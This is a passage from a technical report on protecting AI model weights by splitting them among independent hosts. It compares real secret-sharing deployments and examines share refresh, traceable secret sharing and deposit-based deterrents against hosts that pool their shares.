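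Two of the three hosts also answered to the same government, which could perhaps have ordered them to pool their shares. The state already held both sets of records, but separate ministries kept them under different rules.

Keeping the servers apart slowed the work. Preparing the data took 385 hours over the public internet, compared with 60 hours for a larger test set on a local network. Partway through, Cybernetica moved its server to a data centre near the others, though not in the same building, to shorten the delays.

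In a later study of special-education data, the tax authority and the education ministry hosted servers themselves, according to Cybernetica's *National special education data analysed securely*. The cloud company Zone hosted another and sponsored the study.

### How Firefox got a second operator

*Prio* (Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh, 2017) describes a system for adding up private numbers from many devices. Each device splits its number into shares, each server adds up the shares it receives, and the servers combine only their totals. The individual numbers stay secret as long as at least one server is honest. Firefox and the other Prio deployments below use two servers, so both would have to collude to learn an individual number.

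In 2018, Mozilla tried Prio in a preview version of its Firefox browser. Mozilla's *Testing Privacy-Preserving Telemetry with Prio* (2018) reports that more than 3 million values were collected in six weeks, with totals that matched those from its ordinary system. But Mozilla ran both servers, so it could have combined the shares. According to Stanford Engineering, Mozilla used only non-sensitive data that it was already collecting.

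The following year, Mozilla planned a test, limited to 1% of users of Firefox's preview version, to count the websites on which the browser blocked particular trackers. Mozilla again intended to run both servers and acknowledged that this would not meet Prio's requirement for two independent parties. Its *Next steps in privacy-preserving Telemetry with Prio* (2019) describes the test as a step before involving a second party, which Mozilla had not yet found.

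In October 2023, five years after the first test, Mozilla announced an outside operator, the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), a nonprofit that offers Prio-based data collection through a service called Divvi Up. Pitman (2023) writes in *Divvi Up is providing privacy-preserving metrics for Firefox* that ISRG had worked with Firefox engineers throughout 2022 and 2023.

Mozilla's *Built for Privacy* (2023) justifies trusting ISRG mainly on the basis of reputation. It argues that ISRG would have a strong incentive to refuse if Mozilla tried to persuade it to cheat. The argument is fairly good in ISRG's case because the nonprofit also runs Let's Encrypt, which issues security certificates used by more than 500 million websites. Browsers accept those certificates because they trust the issuer, and ISRG would risk that trust if it colluded to get browser statistics that are of little use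 to it.

The two organisations have personal ties. Josh Aas, who co-founded and runs ISRG, worked at Mozilla for many years, according to Princeton University. That isn't evidence of collusion, but it makes the organisations less separate than their different names suggest.

Mozilla later used the same kind of split reports in a feature that measured whether online advertisements worked. In September 2024, the privacy group noyb filed a complaint because Mozilla had switched the feature on without asking users, according to The Record's *Data privacy watchdog files complaint against Mozilla for new ad tracking feature*. Mozilla defended the feature and offered to clear up the confusion, according to TechRadar's *Mozilla stands by its controversial privacy feature*. The dispute was about consent, which a company doesn't get by using independent servers.

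ISRG still listed Divvi Up among its projects in June 2026. According to Divvi Up, a customer can run the second server itself. If it does, users who want protection from that customer depend entirely on ISRG not to collude with it.

### Separate clouds for Covid statistics

During the Covid-19 pandemic, Apple and Google built a system that warned phone users when they had been near someone infected. Health authorities wanted statistics such as the number of warnings displayed. Apple and Google's *Exposure Notification Privacy-preserving Analytics (ENPA)* (2021) describes how five organisations in the United States produced these statistics with Prio.

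Each phone split its report into two shares and encrypted one for ISRG and the other for the US National Cancer Institute. It sent both to a server run by Apple or Google, which removed identifying details such as the phone's network address and passed each share on. ISRG and the institute each added up the shares they received. MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, combined the totals and gave the results to the health authorities.

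ISRG and the institute could have read individual reports by working together, but they would have needed help from Apple or Google to link a report to a phone. The phones also added random noise before splitting the data. With the setting in the white paper, the chance of changing any one bit was

1 / (e⁸ + 1) ≈ 0.03%

or about one in 3,000. The noise helped to protect people in totals drawn from many thousands of phones. It would have hidden almost nothing from two colluding servers.

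Geoghegan (2022) explains in *Exposure Notifications Private Analytics* that the organisers put one of the two aggregation servers on Amazon's cloud and the other on Google's, so that no single organisation would control both. This took extra work because the software had to run on both clouds. To read a file stored with Google, a program on Amazon's cloud had to exchange credentials four times. Geoghegan warns that a mistake in any of the accounts or permissions involved could undermine the cryptography.

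Testing was also awkward, because it involved at least three organisations that didn't share a release process or even a calendar system. Even so, the service, which ISRG started building in the summer of 2020, had processed over 12 billion metrics by December 2021.

The separation had some gaps. Google's own server received both encrypted shares from each Android phone, and Google's cloud hosted one of the two aggregation servers. If Google had taken that server's key, it would have needed only the other server's key to read the reports. Apple controlled the authority that certified both aggregators' encryption keys, so in principle it could have certified its own keys. But neither company needed such methods to read the reports, because each wrote phone software that handled them before encryption.

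### Iris codes shared among universities

World, formerly Worldcoin, scans people's irises, turns each scan into an iris code, and compares it with the codes of everyone already registered to check that nobody registers twice. In May 2024, the Worldcoin Foundation (2024) announced that it had moved the codes to a multiparty system and deleted the old ones. The project had more than 10 million enrolments by then, according to Biometric Update.

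World then changed both the protocol and the operators. Least Authority's *World* (2024) describes two audits the security company completed in April and November 2024. Between the audits, World went from two servers to three and adopted a different form of secret sharing. The third server did not necessarily make collusion harder, because two colluding servers may still be enough to reconstruct the shared data.

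In 2025, World introduced a version run by the blockchain company Nethermind and groups at the universities of Erlangen-Nuremberg in Germany, KAIST in South Korea and Berkeley in the United States. Biometric Update reports that the two organisations behind World, the World Foundation and Tools for Humanity, don't run any of the servers. This is clearly better than having the party that collects the data also compute on it. The universities are in different countries, and their reputations don't depend on World's success.

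According to Biometric Update, Nethermind stores the iris database and helps run the computation. The arrangement therefore protects the iris codes only if Nethermind can read no more than its own shares.

Regulators and governments have accused World of, among other things, collecting biometric data without proper age checks. Secret sharing does not address such complaints, because it begins after the scan.

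### How the arrangements compare

In the table, "probably two" means that the threshold is inferred from how three-server protocols normally work.

| Deployment | Data shared | Who ran the servers | Who would have to collude | What they could gain | What kept them apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish auction, 2008 | Farmers' bids | Danisco, DKS and SIMAP | Any two | An advantage in contract talks for Danisco; little for the researchers | Opposed interests |
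| Estonian study, 2015 | Tax and education records | Two state bodies and Cybernetica | Probably two | Linked personal records | Contract, data-protection law, code review |
| Firefox tests, 2018–2019 | Browser statistics | Mozilla ran both | Nobody else | Details of users' browsing | Nothing, as Mozilla acknowledged |
| Covid statistics, from 2020 | Reports from phones | ISRG and the National Cancer Institute | Both | Individual reports without names | Reputation, separate clouds |
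| Firefox, from 2023 | Browser statistics | Mozilla and ISRG | Both | Details of users' browsing for Mozilla; little for ISRG | ISRG's reputation |
| World, from 2025 | Iris codes | Nethermind and groups at three universities | Probably two | A lasting identifier for millions of people | Separate institutions and countries, reputation |

Opposed interests seem the strongest of these barriers, because DKS would have harmed its own members by helping Danisco. A contract or a reputation only gives a party something to lose by cheating, and mainly if someone finds out. But opposed interests protected the farmers from only one possible pair, DKS and Danisco, because the researchers could have helped either side.

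### Who chose, paid and supplied the operators?

The organisation that wants the data often chooses who guards it. Mozilla selected ISRG, and World presents its operators as partners. Such an organisation can avoid candidates who might be too accommodating, but also those who might be difficult. In Denmark, neither Danisco nor DKS could impose an auctioneer on the other, and the Estonian tax authority could have withheld its records if it disliked the arrangement. In the other cases, the people whose data were at stake had much less say.

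Legally separate operators can still have financial ties. Google contributed to a funding round of more than $1 million in 2022 for Divvi Up, which ISRG runs, according to Divvi Up. Meta and the Internet Society Foundation gave further support the next year (Gran, 2023, *Divvi Up Receives Funding from Internet Society Foundation and Meta*). Google and Meta make their money from advertising and have an obvious interest in data about users. Several foundations also paid for the work, which makes ISRG less dependent on any one funder. Still, an operator that relies on its customers and their industry for money may be reluctant to accuse them of cheating.

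The operators also tended to run software from a single supplier, which often ran one of the servers too. SIMAP built the Danish system, Cybernetica built Sharemind, and ISRG wrote the server software for the Covid statistics. A flaw in that software or a malicious update to it could expose every operator's shares, even if no operators had agreed to collude.

World kept its own organisations from running the servers, but it helped design the software. Researchers from the Worldcoin Foundation and from two companies that later worked on the 2025 system helped write *Large-Scale MPC* (Bloemen, Gillespie and colleagues, 2024), which presents protocols for checking iris codes. World published the code of its 2024 system, which lets outsiders look for flaws. The operators still have to check that the program they install matches the published code, just as an owner checks the program in a TEE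 before releasing weights to it.

### Small tasks and unwanted data

Most of these servers did far less work than a language model requires. The Danish servers compared supply and demand about a dozen times to find the price, and went online only after bidding had closed. Prio's servers mostly add numbers, and those in the Covid system exchanged files through cloud storage. Their operators could be far apart because nobody was waiting for an immediate answer. The Estonian study involved heavier computation, but it ended after a few months and the hosts deleted their shares.

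The data also had limited resale value. A farmer's bid could help Danisco but was of little use to most other buyers, and it lost value as the market changed. An individual Firefox report is worth very little. Tax records are more sensitive, but a host could hardly sell them openly.

Several operators had their own reasons to keep their shares separate, even if nobody was watching. The Danish parties didn't want to be responsible for the bids, and the Estonian hosts wanted to avoid the legal duties that come with personal data.

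World is the main exception. Crowdfund Insider's *World ID Privacy and Performance Now Enhanced with AMPC* (2025) reports that World's system uses NVIDIA H100 GPUs and can make up to 50 million comparisons per second. At that rate, checking a new iris code against 10 million others would take about a fifth of a second. World also has to keep the codes for as long as it wants to recognise people who try to register again, and nobody can replace an iris after a leak. An intruder who breaks into one server could therefore have years to reach another.

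## Does renewing the shares stop an attacker who breaks in gradually?

An attacker can break into the servers one at a time. An attacker who copies one server's shares in January and another's in June can combine them, even if the first operator noticed the break-in and cleaned its server in February.

Ostrovsky and Yung (1991) studied this kind of attacker, which cryptographers call a mobile attacker, in *How to Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks*. In their model, malicious software moves through a network. Operators clean machines as fast as the attacker infects new ones, so the attacker controls at most a fixed fraction of the machines at any time, but it may eventually have infected all of them.

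The usual defence is share refresh, in which the servers regularly replace their shares with new shares of the same secret. *Proactive Secret Sharing* (Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, 1995) describes the standard method and gives the example of a secret that has to last five years. With a weekly refresh, the attacker has one week instead of five years to break into enough servers.

### How a refresh works

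Herzberg and colleagues start from Adi Shamir's 1979 scheme, which hides the secret in a polynomial and gives each server the polynomial's value at a different point as its share. If two shares are enough to recover the secret, the polynomial is a straight line.

Suppose the modulus is 11, the secret is 7 and the line is 7 + 3*x*. The three servers get the line's values at 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 2 and 5 after wrapping around. One share reveals nothing about the secret, because a line through that point could have any value at 0. Two shares determine the line, so anyone with the first two can recover the secret by doubling the first and subtracting the second, which gives 20 − 2 = 18, or 7 after wrapping around.

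To refresh the shares, the servers add a random line that starts at zero, such as 4*x*. This changes every share but not the secret.

| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 | Secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old shares | 10 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Added | 4 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| New shares | 3 | 10 | 6 | 7 |

Server 1's old share and server 2's new one are both 10. An attacker who combines them with the same formula gets 20 − 10 = 10, which is wrong.

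No single server should choose the 4, since a dishonest one could pass it to the attacker. So each server picks its own number and sends the others their parts. If the servers pick 6, 2 and 7, the total is 15, which wraps around to 4. *Pivot* (2026), which describes a refresh protocol for a shared key, explains that one honest contribution is enough to make the new shares random to the attacker.

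### What the servers have to get right

Renewing the shares stops a gradual attacker only if the attacker controls fewer servers than the threshold in every period. An intruder who is on server 1 during the refresh leaves with both 10 and 3, so it can use the new share later. Herzberg and colleagues therefore count a server compromised during a refresh as compromised in the periods before and after it. Their scheme also requires more than half of the servers to be honest in each period.

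The servers must also erase their old shares. If servers 1 and 2 both kept theirs, then years later an attacker could collect the 10 and the 2 and recover the 7. *Pivot* also requires them to erase the values they received during the refresh and any temporary data, because these could help an attacker link old shares to new ones.

Cojocaru, Kiayias and colleagues (2026) note in *Proactive Secret Sharing without Erasures* that secure erasure is hard to ensure in the real world, and that no scheme for ordinary computers can do without it. They propose a scheme that avoids erasure by using quantum computers, which is of no practical help to an owner today.

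A dishonest server can also ruin the secret by distributing a line that doesn't start at zero. If server 3 used 5 + 7*x* instead of 7*x*, the secret would change from 7 to 12, which wraps around to 1. Herzberg and colleagues prevent this with a check based on powers of a public number. In a small example, the public number is 2 and its powers wrap around at 23. Server 3 publishes 2⁷, which wraps around to 13. It privately sends server 2 the value of its line at 2, which is 14, or 3 after wrapping around at 11. Server 2 checks that 2³ equals 13² modulo 23, and both are 8. With the dishonest line, server 2 would receive 8 instead of 3, and the check would fail because 2⁸ wraps around to 3, not 8.

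With numbers of realistic size, nobody can work out the 7 from the published 13. Server 2 could falsely claim that a check failed, so server 3 can reveal the value it sent and prove that it matches the encrypted message. The others then know which of the two cheated and leave out the cheater's contribution.

Once the operators have cleaned a compromised server, it needs its share back. The other servers can't send it their shares, because it could then recover the secret. Instead, they add to the current line a random line that is zero at that server's position. To restore server 3's share of 6, for example, servers 1 and 2 could add 5(*x* − 3). Server 1 then sends 4 instead of 3, and server 2 sends 5 instead of 10. The line through these points still has the value 6 at position 3, so server 3 recovers its share, but the line starts at 3 instead of at the secret, 7.

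The servers' encryption and signing keys need renewing too, because an intruder who copied them could keep impersonating a server after leaving it.

### How much does refreshing help?

The benefit depends heavily on how long intruders stay. Suppose any two of three servers can recover the secret, and each server has a 0.1% chance of a new break-in each week. The attacker's rough chance of getting two matching shares over five years is as follows.

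| Refresh | How long an intruder stays | Chance of losing the secret |
|---|---|---|
| None | Any length of time | 13% |
| Weekly | 1 week | 0.08% |
| Weekly | 4 weeks | 0.5% |
| Weekly | 26 weeks | 4% |

The calculation assumes that break-ins are independent. It shows why refreshing the shares more often is a poor substitute for finding intruders. If intruders typically stay for six months, refreshing every day instead of every week adds little protection.

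Ostrovsky and Yung assume that detection keeps up with infection. Herzberg and colleagues assume that operators reboot a server as soon as they detect an attack. They also suggest testing every server's share at each refresh, even if nothing seems wrong, in case an attacker has silently altered one. An owner could likewise require hosts to reinstall their servers regularly, without waiting for an alarm.

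### Changing the servers

An owner may want to replace a host that goes out of business, raises its prices or loses the owner's trust, but the 1995 method keeps the same servers. Maram, Zhang and colleagues (2019) designed *CHURP* for blockchains, where computers join and leave, so its servers can transfer a secret to a different group of servers.

The handover is risky because both groups are active at once. If *t* + 1 shares are enough to recover the secret, an attacker who controls *t* servers in the old group and *t* in the new one would have more than enough. CHURP temporarily switches to a scheme that requires 2*t* + 1 shares, refreshes the shares, and then switches back. It does this with a polynomial in two variables, of degree *t* in one and 2*t* in the other.

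For a 256-bit secret and about 100 servers, a handover took 2.9 seconds within one Amazon region and 4.5 seconds across several continents, not counting the delay of writing to a blockchain. The servers exchanged about 2.3 MB in total, compared with 5.3 GB for an earlier scheme. These figures apply when every server follows the protocol; if one doesn't, CHURP falls back on a slower procedure.

Later researchers have mainly worked on larger groups and unreliable networks. Yurek, Xiang and colleagues point out in *Long Live The Honey Badger* that one unexpectedly slow server can hold up earlier protocols. Their protocol tolerates such delays, and its traffic per secret grows only in proportion to the number of servers when it handles many secrets in a batch. Li, Zou and colleagues (2026) write in *Fully Dynamic Verifiable Secret Sharing and its Application to DPSS* that existing protocols for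 networks with predictable delays still require the membership to stay fixed during a handover. That restriction is inconvenient for an open blockchain but hardly matters to an owner with three hosts under contract.

CHURP relies on the old servers to delete their shares, which is a more serious problem for the owner. A host that has just lost a contract has little reason to delete them carefully. If two former hosts of a two-out-of-three system keep matching shares, they can recover the weights at any time, however often the new hosts refresh theirs.

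### A short key and eight terabytes of weights

These methods suit short secrets. An owner that has encrypted its weights homomorphically and split the decryption key among three data centres could renew the key shares every day without changing the encrypted weights. Oasis, a blockchain project, has proposed using CHURP for its key managers, which run in TEEs. It acknowledges that with its existing method, an attacker who compromised one of these TEEs would learn past secrets.

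With secret-shared weights, the whole model is the secret. Under Maram and colleagues' formula for CHURP's traffic, three servers would exchange about 3 kB per secret, or 3,000 TB for a trillion weights if each weight is treated as a separate secret.

Geihs, Schabhüser and Buchmann (2019) tried to make refresh practical for larger data in *Efficient Proactive Secret Sharing for Large Data via Concise Vector Commitments*. They calculate that refreshing 128 kB on three servers with the 1995 method takes 15 MB of broadcasts and over 40,000 exponentiations per server, mostly for the checks. Their method checks many numbers together, which cuts the broadcasts to 120 kB and the exponentiations to about 20,000.

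That is still too much for a large model. A trillion weights take 8 TB per server as 64-bit shares, or 62.5 million times as much data. At that size, the better method would need 7.5 TB of broadcasts and 1.25 trillion exponentiations per server. If a processor core can do 5,000 exponentiations a second, 1,000 cores would need nearly three days. This estimate is optimistic, because the method packs 32 bytes of data into each shared number, while inference needs a separate number for every weight.

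### Refreshing weights from a short seed

Additive shares allow a much simpler refresh. Two servers agree on a short random seed, and each uses it to generate the same long list of random numbers. Server 1 adds these numbers to its shares, and server 2 subtracts them.

In the earlier example with a modulus of 101, the servers share a weight of 6 as 50 and 57. If the next random number is 30, the new shares are 80 and 27, which add up to 107, or 6 after wrapping around. An attacker who adds the old 50 to the new 27 gets 77, which is useless.

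With three additive shares, each pair of servers agrees on its own seed. One server in the pair adds the numbers generated from it, and the other subtracts them. In PUMA, each server stores two of three pieces, but all three servers could update their pieces from one common seed. In either case, the servers exchange at most a few hundred bytes, whatever the size of the model.

The seed must be new and secret. An intruder who could predict it could apply the same change to a stolen share and keep that share up to date. Baron, El Defrawy and colleagues note in *How to Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks, Revisited* that the 1991 model already assumed that an attacker can't predict or reconstruct the random numbers that servers use while they are clean. The servers should therefore agree on the seed using fresh encryption keys and erase it afterwards, because a copy left in a log file would undo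 the refresh.

This method has no check that the servers applied the right numbers. If server 1 added 31 instead of 30, the weight would become 7, and neither server would notice. The owner is in a better position than the users of the 1995 scheme, however, because it still has the original weights. It can send the servers a list of random multipliers, have each one return the weighted total of its shares, and compare the sum with the correct answer. A few such totals would almost certainly reveal any mistake. (A dishonest server could still pass the test with its correct shares and use altered ones for inference.)

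Having the original weights also makes it easier for the owner to recover from a lost share. The remaining additive shares can't be used to rebuild it, because all of them are needed to reconstruct the weights, but the owner can split the originals again and send a new set.

### How long would it take to rewrite the shares?

Each server still has to rewrite all 8 TB of its shares. If its storage reads and writes at 5 GB per second, reading the shares takes 27 minutes and writing them back takes another 27. Ten such storage systems in parallel would finish in about five minutes. A few processor cores should be able to generate the random numbers fast enough, so a nightly refresh seems feasible. In PUMA's arrangement, each server rewrites 16 TB, which takes twice as long.

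The servers also need to switch over together, since one server's old shares don't work with another's new ones. If they keep answering questions during the refresh, they need room for both old and new shares. They have to keep the old shares until every server has finished, in case one fails halfway through.

Erasing terabytes is less reliable than erasing a short key. Solid-state drives often write new data to a different place and leave the old data behind for a while. The servers can get around this by encrypting the stored shares under a new key each period and then destroying the old key. But an honest operator may still have copies they forgot about in backups or virtual machine snapshots.

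### The masks need refreshing too

In the faster designs, the servers compute with the opened *W* − *B* and their shares of the random mask *B*, so refreshing only the shares of the weights *W* would achieve nothing. In the earlier example, the weight is 6, the mask is 4 and both servers know the difference, 2. Their shares of the mask are 61 and 44. An attacker who steals 61 in January and 44 in June can add them to get 105, which wraps around to 4, and then add 2 to get the weight.

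The servers can refresh their shares of the mask with a seed in the same way, which is enough if there is no independent dealer. A dealer knows the mask, so an attacker could steal the mask, 4, from the dealer in January and the 2 from either server in June. To prevent this, the mask has to change as well as its shares.

The dealer and the servers could do this with another common seed. If the seed produces 30, the servers add 30 to the opened difference, which becomes 32. The dealer subtracts 30 from its mask of 4, which gives −26 and wraps around to 75. The new 32 and 75 still add up to 6 after wrapping around, but the dealer's old 4 and the servers' new 32 add up to 36.

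The servers also have to refresh or delete unused Beaver triples. Otherwise, an attacker who gets one server's shares of a triple before the refresh and the other's afterwards can reconstruct *A* and *C* = *AB*, and with enough triples can solve for *B*.

Function secret sharing keys are harder to refresh because they aren't simple sums. The dealer would probably have to replace them, and they are so large that a service that refreshes every night should avoid having many left over.

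A language model also caches numbers from earlier in a conversation to avoid recomputing them. If the servers keep the same shares of this cache across a refresh, an attacker who breaks into one server before the refresh and the other after it could combine the two shares to reconstruct the cache. The cache mainly reveals the user's conversation, but it also depends on the weights. The servers can refresh its shares from a seed, like any other additive shares, or delete the cache and recompute it when the user returns.

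### Attackers that refreshing doesn't stop

If an attacker has already combined enough shares to recover the weights, renewing the shares doesn't affect its copy, just as revocation doesn't affect a copy taken from a TEE.

Refreshing also doesn't help against an attacker who can break into enough servers in the same period. If the servers run the same operating system or inference software, an attacker who finds one previously unknown flaw in it could break into all of them in an afternoon. Using different software on each server would reduce this risk, but it would mean more work for the owner and more code to audit.

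The mobile attacker is an intruder whom the operator wants to remove, but a dishonest host is present in every period, and rebooting the server doesn't get rid of it. In a two-out-of-three system, that host already has one of the two shares it needs, so a single break-in at either of the other hosts gives it the weights. It can also secretly keep its old shares, and the owner can't check that it erased them. If two hosts collude, they don't need old shares, because they have two matching current ones however often the servers refresh them.

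## Can share holders who pool their shares be caught?

Ordinary secret sharing leaves no evidence of who colluded. In the earlier example, three servers hold 10, 2 and 5, which are points on a line. Any two servers can recover the secret, 7, and every pair gets the same result, so the recovered secret can't be used to identify which two colluded.

Finding a share in a thief's possession doesn't prove who leaked it either. Anyone with the 10 and the 2 can extend the line and calculate server 3's share, so the 5 may have come from the other two servers. *Traceable Verifiable Secret Sharing and Applications* (Baghery, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2025) finds the same weakness in the practical schemes built on Shamir's method. The owner also knows every share, because it created them, so an accused host can claim that the owner planted the evidence.

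### What the owner has to prove

*Traceable Secret Sharing and Applications* (Goyal, Song and Srinivasan, 2021) aims to meet two requirements. The owner should be able to use leaked shares, or a device that uses them, to identify at least one host that leaked and prove it to a court. The owner should also be unable to forge such a proof against an innocent host, even with the help of all the other hosts. Cryptographers call this second requirement non-imputability.

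Goyal and colleagues imagine a buyer who advertises on the internet, offering $100 for each disguised share of a company's secret. Each host runs its share through a function that disguises it, perhaps by encrypting it. A program called a reconstruction box then recovers the secret from enough disguised shares. With ordinary secret sharing, a host could safely accept the offer, because the owner could have computed the same disguised share, so it wouldn't prove in court that the host had sold it.

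To trace a leak in this model, the owner needs the disguising functions, the disguised shares and the box. The owner might get them by posing as the buyer, purchasing them later or obtaining them from the police. Goyal and colleagues say that no one can be identified without the disguised shares.

Non-imputability prevents a dishonest owner from framing a host, but a host can still be blamed for a theft. A valid proof shows that the host's share got out, but an intruder may have stolen it.

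### A secret that the owner doesn't know

In Goyal and colleagues' scheme, each share contains random bit strings that only the host knows. The owner and the host create the share together in a two-party computation, which gives the owner only the strings' values under a one-way function. Such a function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, so if the owner later produces one of the strings, that string must have been leaked. A judge can check the string by applying the function again.

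The scheme hides each bit of the host's Shamir share by combining a string *L*, which only the host knows, with a string *R*, which the owner chooses. The hidden bit is 0 if the number of positions where both strings have a 1 is even, and 1 if it is odd. For example, if *L* is 1011 and *R* is 1101, both have a 1 in the first and last positions, so the hidden bit is 0. The owner splits *R* among all the hosts, so a large enough group can reconstruct it and uncover the bit.

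Suppose the owner has obtained the box and a host's disguised share. The owner can't read *L* in the share, but can give it to the box along with made-up shares for the other hosts, chosen to set *R* to any value. If *R* is 1000, the box's answer depends on the first bit of *L*. If *R* is 0100, it depends on the second, and so on. A real box may often be wrong, so the owner uses random values of *R* and a decoding method that works even if the box is right only slightly more than half the time.

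The owner also has to work out which host to test. It starts with shares of one secret and replaces them with shares of another, one host and one bit at a time. The box's answers change when the owner reaches a host that leaked.

The shares are large because every bit of the secret needs its own *L* and *R*, each as long as the whole secret. A 32-byte key therefore needs shares of 16 KB. The main guarantee also applies only if at least four shares are needed to recover the secret, so it doesn't cover the usual designs for inference, in which two servers are enough.

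Goyal and colleagues extend the scheme to hosts that pool their shares before disguising them, provided the pooling hosts are too few to recover the secret. They leave open what happens if the hosts and the buyer run a multiparty computation that gives the buyer only the secret.

### Two queries to a sealed box

Boneh, Partap and Rotem made tracing much more efficient in 2024. Hoffmann's *Traceable Secret Sharing Based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem* describes their model, in which a few hosts build their shares into a box and sell it. The box contains too few shares to recover the secret on its own, but it recovers the secret once the buyer adds the missing ones. The tracer can't look inside the box and can only try different inputs.

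For example, take the line 7 + 3*x* without wrap-around, and suppose two shares are enough. The box contains the share at position 4, whose value is 19. The tracer gives it a made-up share at position 2 with value 11. The box draws a line through the two points and returns the line's value at zero, which is 3. The tracer then raises its made-up value by 4, to 15, and the box returns 11, which is 8 higher.

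The line has turned about the point inside the box. It moved twice as far at 0 as at 2, so the hidden point must be twice as far from 0 as from 2, on the far side of 2, which puts it at position 4. If the threshold is higher, the box can contain several shares, and the tracer has to find a polynomial that gives all their positions.

Positions are public in Shamir's scheme, but Boneh and colleagues make each host's position random and secret, and give the tracer only its value under a one-way function. A tracer that can produce the position must therefore have got it from the box. Including the position doubles the size of a share, so a 32-byte key needs 64 bytes per host. Their version of Blakley's scheme, in which each share is a line or plane through a hidden point, also needs 64 bytes per host.

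According to Baghery and colleagues, this proof assumes that the party that creates the shares is honest and separate from the tracer. An owner that splits its own key creates the shares and knows all the positions. A court might want an independent party to create the shares instead, but that party would then learn the key.

Baghery and colleagues avoid this by having each host choose the identifying part of its own share. The others receive only a commitment, a value that fixes the host's choice without revealing it. Positions stay public, so the hosts can refresh their shares by the 1995 method, which requires them to know each other's positions.

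Hoffmann's own scheme gives each host a secret divisor and the remainder when the secret is divided by it. If the secret is 52 and the divisors are 7 and 11, the remainders are 3 and 8, and 52 is the only number below 77 that fits both. A tracer can work out the divisors in a box from its answers. By choosing divisors of different sizes or with common factors, an owner can decide which groups of hosts can recover the secret. For instance, it could require one host from each of two rival countries. However, a single share rules out some possible secrets. Hoffmann considers this acceptable for a random key, but the scheme would protect weights poorly because they are far from random.

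### Boxes that mislead the tracer

A seller can design a box to defeat these tests. Baghery and colleagues point out that tracing in the earlier schemes takes at least two queries, so a box that destroys itself after one would prevent tracing. A tracer with a copy of the software could restart the box, but not if it runs on the seller's own server.

Their own answer is to require that every use of a share come with a proof that the share is genuine and belongs to a particular host. They argue that no buyer would pay for a share without that proof. That seems right if the share is useful only in a system that checks the proof. But a buyer of model weights can test the shares more simply, by reconstructing the model and seeing whether it works.

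*Traceable Secret Sharing Revisited* (Goyal, Jain and Partap, 2025) shows that it is easy to build boxes for which the guarantees of all previous work fail. It proposes stricter definitions and new schemes that meet them, one of which needs only one-way functions. *Information-Theoretic Strong Traceable Secret Sharing Schemes* (Farràs and Guiot, 2026) proves an impossibility result for boxes that remember earlier queries.

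| Scheme | What the tracer needs | Share of a 32-byte key | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shamir | Tracing is impossible | 32 bytes | Any group gets the same secret |
| Goyal, Song and Srinivasan | Disguised shares and the box | 16 KB | Colluders can run a joint protocol |
| Boneh and colleagues | Repeated use of the box | 64 bytes | The box can refuse a second query |
| Baghery and colleagues | Shares with proofs attached | 64 or 96 bytes | The buyer may not want a proof |

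### Deposits and informers

An owner can give the colluders a reason to betray each other instead of waiting for a box to turn up. *Rational Threshold Cryptosystems* (Yakira, Grayevsky and Asayag, 2019) proposed an early version of this for parties that jointly hold a key and want to make money. The parties leave deposits with an escrow service, which takes money from those who break the rules and redistributes it. The service can be a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds money and pays it out by fixed rules.

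*Collusion-Deterrent Threshold Information Escrow* (Mangipudi, Lu and colleagues, 2021) applies the idea to messages that should stay secret until some condition is met, such as sealed auction bids. Several agents hold shares of the decryption key, and without a deterrent they could collude to open a message early without anyone noticing. The agents therefore post the deposits, and lose them if they collude.

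Someone still has to prove that the share holders colluded. Dziembowski, Faust and colleagues proposed a way to do this in 2024, called secret sharing with snitching. The cryptographers' association IACR (2025) says, in a notice about later work, that every leak of the secret produces a proof of misconduct unless a large group of colluders trust one another.

The scheme relies on a calculation that is easy on one machine but impractical for several machines to do jointly in a multiparty computation, so colluders have to do it on a single machine to learn the secret. That machine's operator sees enough to prove that another host took part. This closes the gap that Goyal and colleagues left open in 2021, because the colluders can't hide the reconstruction inside a secure protocol.

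Suppose two hosts each deposit $10 million, and a smart contract pays a host's deposit to anyone who proves that host colluded. If they collude, at least one of them can take the other's deposit. A host that expects this should refuse to collude. The deposit size needed depends on what the weights are worth to the hosts.

The colluders could make informing unprofitable by signing a second contract, in which each deposits $20 million and forfeits it if they inform on the other. The German research centre ATHENE (2025) reports that a stronger 2025 version of snitching still works when colluders coordinate through smart contracts.

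Deposits do little to deter hosts that aren't motivated by money. Gong, Kate and colleagues (2025) distinguish rational share holders, whom a penalty can deter, from malicious ones. If one government directs both hosts, they already trust each other enough not to inform on each other, and the government can replace their deposits. An intruder who breaks into both servers has no deposit to lose and might even be able to use the proof to claim the hosts' deposits, so a careful host would want to be paid for that risk.

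### Sharing a key and sharing the weights

All these schemes work best for a short secret that someone has to reassemble before using it. An owner could encrypt its weights, split the data key among several hosts, and have a TEE collect enough shares at start-up. Adding 32 bytes or even 16 KB to each share would add little overhead.

But hosts with enough shares have no reason to build a box. They can reassemble the key in private, decrypt the weights and delete the key. The stolen file is identical to the owner's original, so it contains no trace of anyone's share. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge in their 2021 paper that traceable sharing becomes meaningless once enough servers reconstruct the secret together. Boneh and colleagues also assume in their model that the box holds too few shares to reconstruct the secret.

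Tracing is therefore mainly useful against a host that is still looking for partners. The owner could pose as a buyer and advertise for shares, so a host that answered any such advertisement would risk exposing itself to the owner. This is a deterrent when there are many share holders who don't know each other. With only two or three hosts, a dishonest one would probably approach another directly, and the owner would depend on the other to report it.

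If the hosts use shares of the weights for inference, tracing is much harder. The usual protocols require linear shares, which servers can add without exchanging messages, but Goyal and colleagues' traceable shares are not linear. The identifying part that Baghery and colleagues add to a share isn't needed to reconstruct the secret, so colluders could leave it out when they pool the rest.

Goyal and colleagues designed a protocol for computing on private data with traceable shares. It has to make the input and every intermediate value traceable, because a host could otherwise sell the intermediate values instead of the input. But the guaranteed chance of catching a leaker is roughly inversely proportional to the number of steps in the computation. If a model uses a trillion weights for each token, one token takes at least a trillion steps, so the guarantee would be on the order of one in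 a trillion. The true chance may be higher, but an owner couldn't count on it. The protocol also assumes semi-honest servers.

Snitching seems even less suitable. It requires a secret that several machines can't practically process in a joint computation, but servers that run a model on shares have to process the weights that way. Colluders could reconstruct the weights with the same protocol the servers use to answer users' questions.

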